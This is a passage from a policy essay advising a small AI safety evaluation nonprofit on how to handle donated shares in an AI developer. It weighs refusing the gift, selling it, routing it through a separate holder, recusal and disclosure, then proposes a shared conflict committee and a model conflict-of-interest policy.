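Refusing the shares costs the nonprofit $30 million, or three years of spending, and takes almost no staff time. It leaves little conflict, because the nonprofit's reports can't change the price of anything it owns. Lock-ups and donor restrictions don't matter, since they bind only shareholders.

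The board could ask the engineer to sell the shares and donate cash instead. The engineer would usually owe capital gains tax on the sale, which could leave less to give, while a charity that sells donated shares generally owes none. A cash gift would not give the nonprofit a stake in the company's share price, but the nonprofit would still have a major donor who works for a company it studies.

The board should also check whether the developer gave some of the shares. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic matches employees' pledges with its own stock, adding three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for every share that newer employees pledge. If the $30 million included a three-to-one match, the engineer would have given $7.5 million and the developer $22.5 million. A nonprofit that refuses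 money from developers would break its own rule by accepting the match, even if the engineer chose where it went.

### Selling the shares on receipt

If the nonprofit sells the shares at once, it keeps the $30 million, minus small trading costs, and no longer profits when the developer does well. The sale takes a few days, mostly to open an account and instruct a broker. The nonprofit still has a conflict of interest because it is grateful to the engineer and hopes for another gift.

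Even a short delay in selling can be expensive. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later, so a $30 million holding would have lost about $2.9 million, or 29 percent of this nonprofit's annual budget. The price could have risen instead, but a small organization would struggle to absorb a loss that large.

Before anyone offers shares to the nonprofit, the board should adopt a rule for selling them, so that no sale looks like trading on confidential findings. A broker can then follow the rule without asking anyone at the nonprofit.

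A lock-up would delay the sale. For most holders of Anthropic shares, it lasts up to 180 days after the listing, though it could end sooner once the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The cofounders' lock-up lasts up to 365 days. Pollard reports that many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring, so charities may be able to sell many of these gifts soon after they arrive. A charity that already owned shares at the listing might have to wait months.

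Unlisted shares can be harder to sell. In February 2026, before its listing, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale or transfer of its stock was void without its board's approval. A rule like that lets a developer decide whether an organization that assesses it can dispose of its shares and end the conflict of interest. Before accepting unlisted shares, a nonprofit should therefore ask the developer to approve a later sale, and refuse the shares if the developer won't agree.

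A donor's written condition could block the sale of donated shares for much longer than a lock-up would, so the board should reject any such condition before it accepts the gift.

### Moving the shares to a separate holder

Another organization could own the shares and pay the nonprofit over time. US charities often use donor-advised funds or supporting organizations for this, and different people control the sale of the shares in each.

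A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity called the sponsoring organization. According to the IRS, the sponsor legally controls a contribution once the donor makes it, but the donor can still advise on how to invest the money and which charities should receive it. The sponsor therefore decides when to sell donated shares. According to the Council on Foundations' *Legal Background on the Charitable Purpose of Donor-Advised Funds*, the donor receives a tax deduction in exchange for giving up ownership and control, and the sponsor must tell donors this. Donors may still expect more influence than they have. Bloomberg Law discusses a donor's claim that Fidelity Charitable, a large sponsor, made false promises.

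If the engineer gives the shares to a donor-advised fund, the nonprofit receives only cash, so it has no stake in the share price. But the engineer can recommend a different charity at any time, and the fund doesn't have to pay out anything in a given year. If the engineer recommended $3 million for the nonprofit every year, 30 percent of its budget would depend on one of the developer's employees, who could stop recommending grants after one harsh report. A single grant of the full amount would be safer. The engineer could also use an account that can pay only this nonprofit, which US law does not treat as a donor-advised fund.

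A supporting organization is a separate charity that exists to support one or more other charities. Its own board decides when to sell its shares, and tax law forbids major donors from controlling it. The law recognizes three types, which differ in how closely they are tied to the charity they support:

- **Type I:** the research nonprofit normally appoints most of the supporting organization's board.
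- **Type II:** the same people control both organizations.
- **Type III:** the boards can be mostly separate, but the research nonprofit must have a significant voice in the supporting organization's investment policy.

None of these types gives the holder complete independence, but Type III is the best choice here because the nonprofit can use its voice once, at the start, to ask for a policy of selling the shares as soon as possible. It should then leave every trade to the holder's board. The nonprofit could also require the holder to follow the nonprofit's conflict rules. The AAMC task force similarly wanted hospitals that operated under a university's research approval to adopt rules at least as strict as the university's.

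Having a separate entity hold the shares protects the nonprofit from accusations about the timing of trades, but the conflict remains as long as the nonprofit receives the earnings. The AAU excluded an affiliated foundation from its definition of a conflict only if the structure effectively eliminated the foundation's own conflict, as when the foundation funds a project and keeps no financial interest in it. A foundation that kept the developer's shares while funding research on the developer would probably not qualify for this exclusion.

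Fixed payments would weaken the conflict further. The holder could promise the nonprofit $2 million a year for ten years and give anything left over to charities that do no work on AI. The nonprofit would not benefit from a rise in the share price, and if the price immediately fell by a third, the holder would still have the $20 million it had promised. The nonprofit would give up about $10 million at the original share price.

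If lawyers charged $75,000 to set up a supporting organization, and its accounts, insurance and tax filings cost $50,000 a year, the total over five years would be $325,000, or about 1 percent of the gift. The nonprofit would also have to find several competent directors who don't already work with it. That may be worth doing for shares that will take years to sell, but not for shares a broker could sell tomorrow. A lock-up could prevent the nonprofit from transferring the shares to the supporting organization, and a donor's restriction might still apply after the transfer.

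Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the main funders of Coefficient Giving, have placed their own Anthropic stake with a separate holder. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they had moved it into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid personally profiting, Pollard reports. The transfer addresses their personal gain, but outsiders can't check who runs the nonprofit or which organizations will receive the money because the couple haven't named it.

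### Keeping the shares and no longer assessing the developer

If the nonprofit stops assessing the developer, it can't publish a biased report on that company. But it still owns $30 million of the developer's shares, and its reports on rivals could affect the value of those shares. It might also avoid recommending a regulation that would reduce the industry's profits.

Not studying a developer whose shares it holds would cost the nonprofit no money directly, but it would waste expertise. If six of its thirty staff specialize in that developer, at $150,000 a year each, the nonprofit would have to find other work for people who cost it $900,000 a year. It would also have to leave that developer out of any comparison of the leading developers.

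The nonprofit would also have to stay out of public arguments about the developer. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety announced in a press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had signed a statement criticizing the company's safety branding. A nonprofit that owned Anthropic shares and followed this rule could not have signed the statement or publicly disputed it, so nobody could have inferred its view from its silence.

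A short pause in research on the company is easier to defend, because neither a lock-up nor a donor's restriction prevents it. If the nonprofit can sell its shares in four months and has no urgent findings, it can postpone a planned report until then. It could also pay another organization to do the assessment and give up any right to approve the result. If a donor requires the nonprofit to keep the shares for ten years, a pause would mean abandoning the subject.

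### Keeping the shares and relying on disclosure and outside review

The nonprofit could keep both its shares and its research program, print the model statement above in each report, and hire an outside reviewer. The full conflict of interest would remain. If the reviewer charges $10,000 per report and the nonprofit publishes eight reports a year on AI developers, the reviews would cost $80,000 a year. Authors might also spend two more days on each report answering the reviewer.

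Outside review is useful only if the reviewer has some power. The nonprofit should let the reviewer publish objections that the authors reject. It should also give the reviewer a list of projects it considered and dropped, because these don't appear in finished reports.

During a lock-up, the nonprofit can still disclose its shares and hire a reviewer, which is a reasonable way to continue important work for the six months until it can sell. Disclosure and review are much weaker as a permanent arrangement, because the nonprofit still has the $30 million incentive even if the reviewer is good. For an organization that assesses developers, the best default is to sell shares as soon as it receives them.

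### Which safeguards suit thirty people

Many university safeguards cost a small organization very little. The costs below are rough estimates for the nonprofit in the example.

| University safeguard | Version for a small nonprofit | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Two pages that the board approves | 30 hours of work, once |
| Threshold | 1 percent of annual spending, or $100,000 | One hour a quarter to compare holdings with planned projects |
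| Outside monitoring | One independent reviewer per report | $10,000 per report |
| Disclosure in publications | A few sentences in each report | Less than an hour per report |
| Investment office | A broker with standing instructions to sell | Ordinary trading costs |
| Separate conflict committee | A committee shared with other nonprofits | About $24,000 a year |

Some smaller procedures would also be easy to adopt. The AAMC task force wanted somebody to ask ethics board members about financial conflicts before each meeting and record their answers in the minutes. It also wanted a central record of all recusal decisions. A nonprofit's board could do both with one question on its agenda and a shared spreadsheet.

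The nonprofit is too small to run its own investment office; MIT's employs more people than the nonprofit does. A separate committee would also be difficult to form. The AAMC task force wanted members outside the direct line of authority over research, which excludes the executive director. If one of the other four board members owns shares in the developer, only three people are left to review the case. Those three probably approved the budget that the shares help pay for, and may have chosen the director whose research they have to judge.

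### A committee shared by several nonprofits

The AAU suggested that a university's review group could include officials from peer institutions. Small nonprofits could go further and share one committee. For example, five nonprofits could each appoint one member and together choose two people from outside the field, such as a university's conflict-of-interest officer and a retired auditor. When a case concerns one of the nonprofits, its appointee would step aside and the other six members would decide what to recommend.

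If the committee hears ten cases a year and each takes six people two days, it will need 120 person-days a year. At $1,000 a day, that would cost $120,000, or $24,000 for each nonprofit. The AAU noted in its advice on researchers' personal conflicts that a single campus-wide committee helps a university treat similar cases alike. A shared committee could do the same for nonprofits. It would also gain experience faster than a board that receives one large gift of shares in ten years.

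Small organizations have pooled their resources to pay for expertise before. According to Tech Policy Press, more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after an explosion at a brewery in 1865. It became the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now certify vehicles and medical devices. The comparison is imperfect because an evaluator's leniency toward a company, unlike a boiler explosion, may never be noticed.

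The main weakness of a shared committee is that its members may have the same conflict. If three of the five nonprofits own shares in one developer, their appointees all have a reason to think such holdings are harmless. Members should step aside whenever their employer owns shares in the developer under review or one of its competitors. In this example, two appointees and the two outsiders would remain if the other two nonprofits own no shares in a competitor. The nonprofits may also share a major funder with a stake in the developer, and only the outsiders can judge that conflict freely.

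The committee also needs to protect confidential research. It can usually decide what to do about a holding by looking at the holding's size, the project's topic and the publication date, without seeing any findings. Even a topic can be sensitive, so members should promise not to trade in the companies concerned or tell their employers about the case.

Like a university's conflict committee, this committee could only advise. To give its advice some force, the nonprofits could agree to publish every recommendation, with confidential details removed, and state whether the board followed it.

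### Objections to strict rules

If a nonprofit sold its $30 million of shares early and they then doubled in value, it would miss out on another three years of funding for its safety work. Some supporters of AI safety also argue that shares in AI companies are a useful hedge, because they will probably rise if AI advances quickly, which is when the world most needs safety research.

Hedging is reasonable, but it is a poor reason for an evaluator to own a large stake in a company it assesses. A broad technology fund would provide some of the same benefit with much less money in any one developer. Donors and organizations that don't evaluate companies can also hold the shares and make grants later.

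Many AI safety groups depend on the fortunes of AI companies through their donors. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the field's next wave of funding depends on companies listing their shares. If those shares fall sharply, a nonprofit that also holds them could lose much of its savings in the same year that its donors cut their gifts. Selling its shares gives the nonprofit money that doesn't depend on the same companies.

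Critics could also object that strict rules exclude the people who know the most. Former employees of AI developers understand how these companies work, but Tech Policy Press points out that they often can't sell their equity for some time. If a nonprofit barred all of them from its assessments, it might have nobody left to spot a misleading claim about a developer's training methods.

Selling the organization's own shares solves this problem because everyone can keep working. When staff own shares, a rule can separate advice from decisions. A former employee of the developer who can't yet sell their shares could disclose the holding, explain the developer's systems to colleagues and sell when possible, while someone else chose the tests and approved the conclusions. That person must have real authority. The AAMC task force warned that senior professors might avoid scrutiny by putting a junior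 colleague nominally in charge of a study.

It also helps if several organizations can assess each developer. Tech Policy Press proposes that assessors who work with a single AI company rotate after a set period. More groups would then learn how to test each company, and a committee would less often have to accept the argument that a conflicted group is the only one able to do the work.

Another objection, and a correct one, is that a donor's wishes can influence a nonprofit long after it sells the shares. Staff will remember that an engineer who believes in the developer paid for three years of their work. They may hope for another gift, especially if the donor is very rich.

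The pledges by Anthropic's cofounders could create hope of future funding on a large scale. The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Canelakes reports that the pledges are revocable and that the cofounders haven't decided who will receive the money. Any nonprofit that might be chosen has a reason to stay on good terms with the cofounders, even if it owns no shares.

A nonprofit can limit donors' influence by spreading one large gift over many years, so that it depends less on the next gift. It can also keep donors away from its researchers and cap how much of its budget comes from any one company's employees. The director of an animal welfare charity told Pollard that groups in the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. The movement lost a major backer when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency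 business collapsed.

### Evaluators, grantmakers and technical research groups

An evaluator has the strongest reason to sell its shares, because it judges particular companies in its reports and may see their confidential information. Its rules should cover shares in every major developer.

A disclosure statement in a grantmaker's reports would not help much, because its rejections usually stay private. The grantmaker should check its own holdings and its main funders' holdings when a proposal arrives, and let an outside reviewer read a sample of rejected proposals about AI developers. A separate investment manager and an exclusion list are more useful to a grantmaker with a large endowment than to a small evaluator, because the grantmaker may need to keep investments for decades.

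A grantmaker should also consider investments in competitors of the firms its grantees study. For example, Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which, according to Stan, runs on a $36 million grant and investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. A policy that covered only shares in OpenAI would have missed this connection, though there is no sign that it influenced the investigation.

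A group whose technical research doesn't focus on particular companies needs lighter rules. Most papers on mathematical tools for understanding neural networks, for example, will hardly affect any developer's share price. Such a group could keep a modest holding, disclose it, and review only projects that name a developer, compare companies' models, or test a safety method that a developer relies on.

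An AI safety nonprofit should also check its purchases for conflicts of interest. The AAMC task force thought institutions might need to look closely at cases where people who oversee research help decide on major purchases from a company that sponsors it. A technical group may spend a large part of its budget on one developer's models. If it also owns that developer's shares, someone who had no part in choosing the models or the investment should approve the contract.

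### A model policy

This policy is for an evaluator like the nonprofit in the example, and refers to the evaluator as "the Institute." Some clauses are based on the AAMC task force's rules for research on people, but apply them to other research as well.

| Clause | Origin |
|---|---|
| **1. Scope.** This policy covers shares in AI developers that the Institute owns or expects to receive, including shares that another body holds for its benefit. Board members and managers must report their own holdings every year. | Annual reports from the AAMC; the rest is an adaptation |
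| **2. Gifts.** The Institute accepts shares only if the donor sets no conditions on their sale or on its research. It treats a company's matching shares as a gift from the company. | Adaptation of the AAU's firewall conditions |
| **3. Sale.** A broker sells all shares in AI developers within 30 days of receipt, or of the end of any lock-up. Nobody at the Institute may change the timing. | Adaptation; the AAU lists reducing a stake as one option |
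| **4. Review.** The conflict committee reviews any unlisted shares, and any listed holding above 1 percent of annual spending that the Institute cannot sell within 30 days. | Adaptation of the AAMC's thresholds |
| **5. Presumption.** The Institute does not keep a holding that it could sell, unless the committee finds compelling reasons and sets an end date. | Adaptation; the AAMC's presumption is against the research |
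| **6. Separation.** Nobody who directs research or approves reports may manage investments. | AAMC |
| **7. Committee.** The Institute shares a committee with other nonprofits. It includes at least two outsiders, and members with a conflict step aside. | Peer reviewers from the AAU; outsiders and recusal from the AAMC; sharing is an adaptation |
| **8. Outside review.** While the Institute holds shares above the threshold in clause 4, an independent expert reviews its reports on AI developers and its list of dropped projects, and may publish objections. | Adaptation of the AAMC's outside monitoring |
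| **9. Disclosure.** Every report on an AI developer states any shares in that company or its competitors that the Institute holds or sold in the past year. | Disclosure in publications from the AAMC; competitors and past holdings are adaptations |
| **10. Publication.** The Institute publishes this policy, and the board reviews it every year. The Institute also publishes the committee's recommendations and whether the board followed them. | Public policy and periodic review from the AAU; publishing recommendations is an adaptation |
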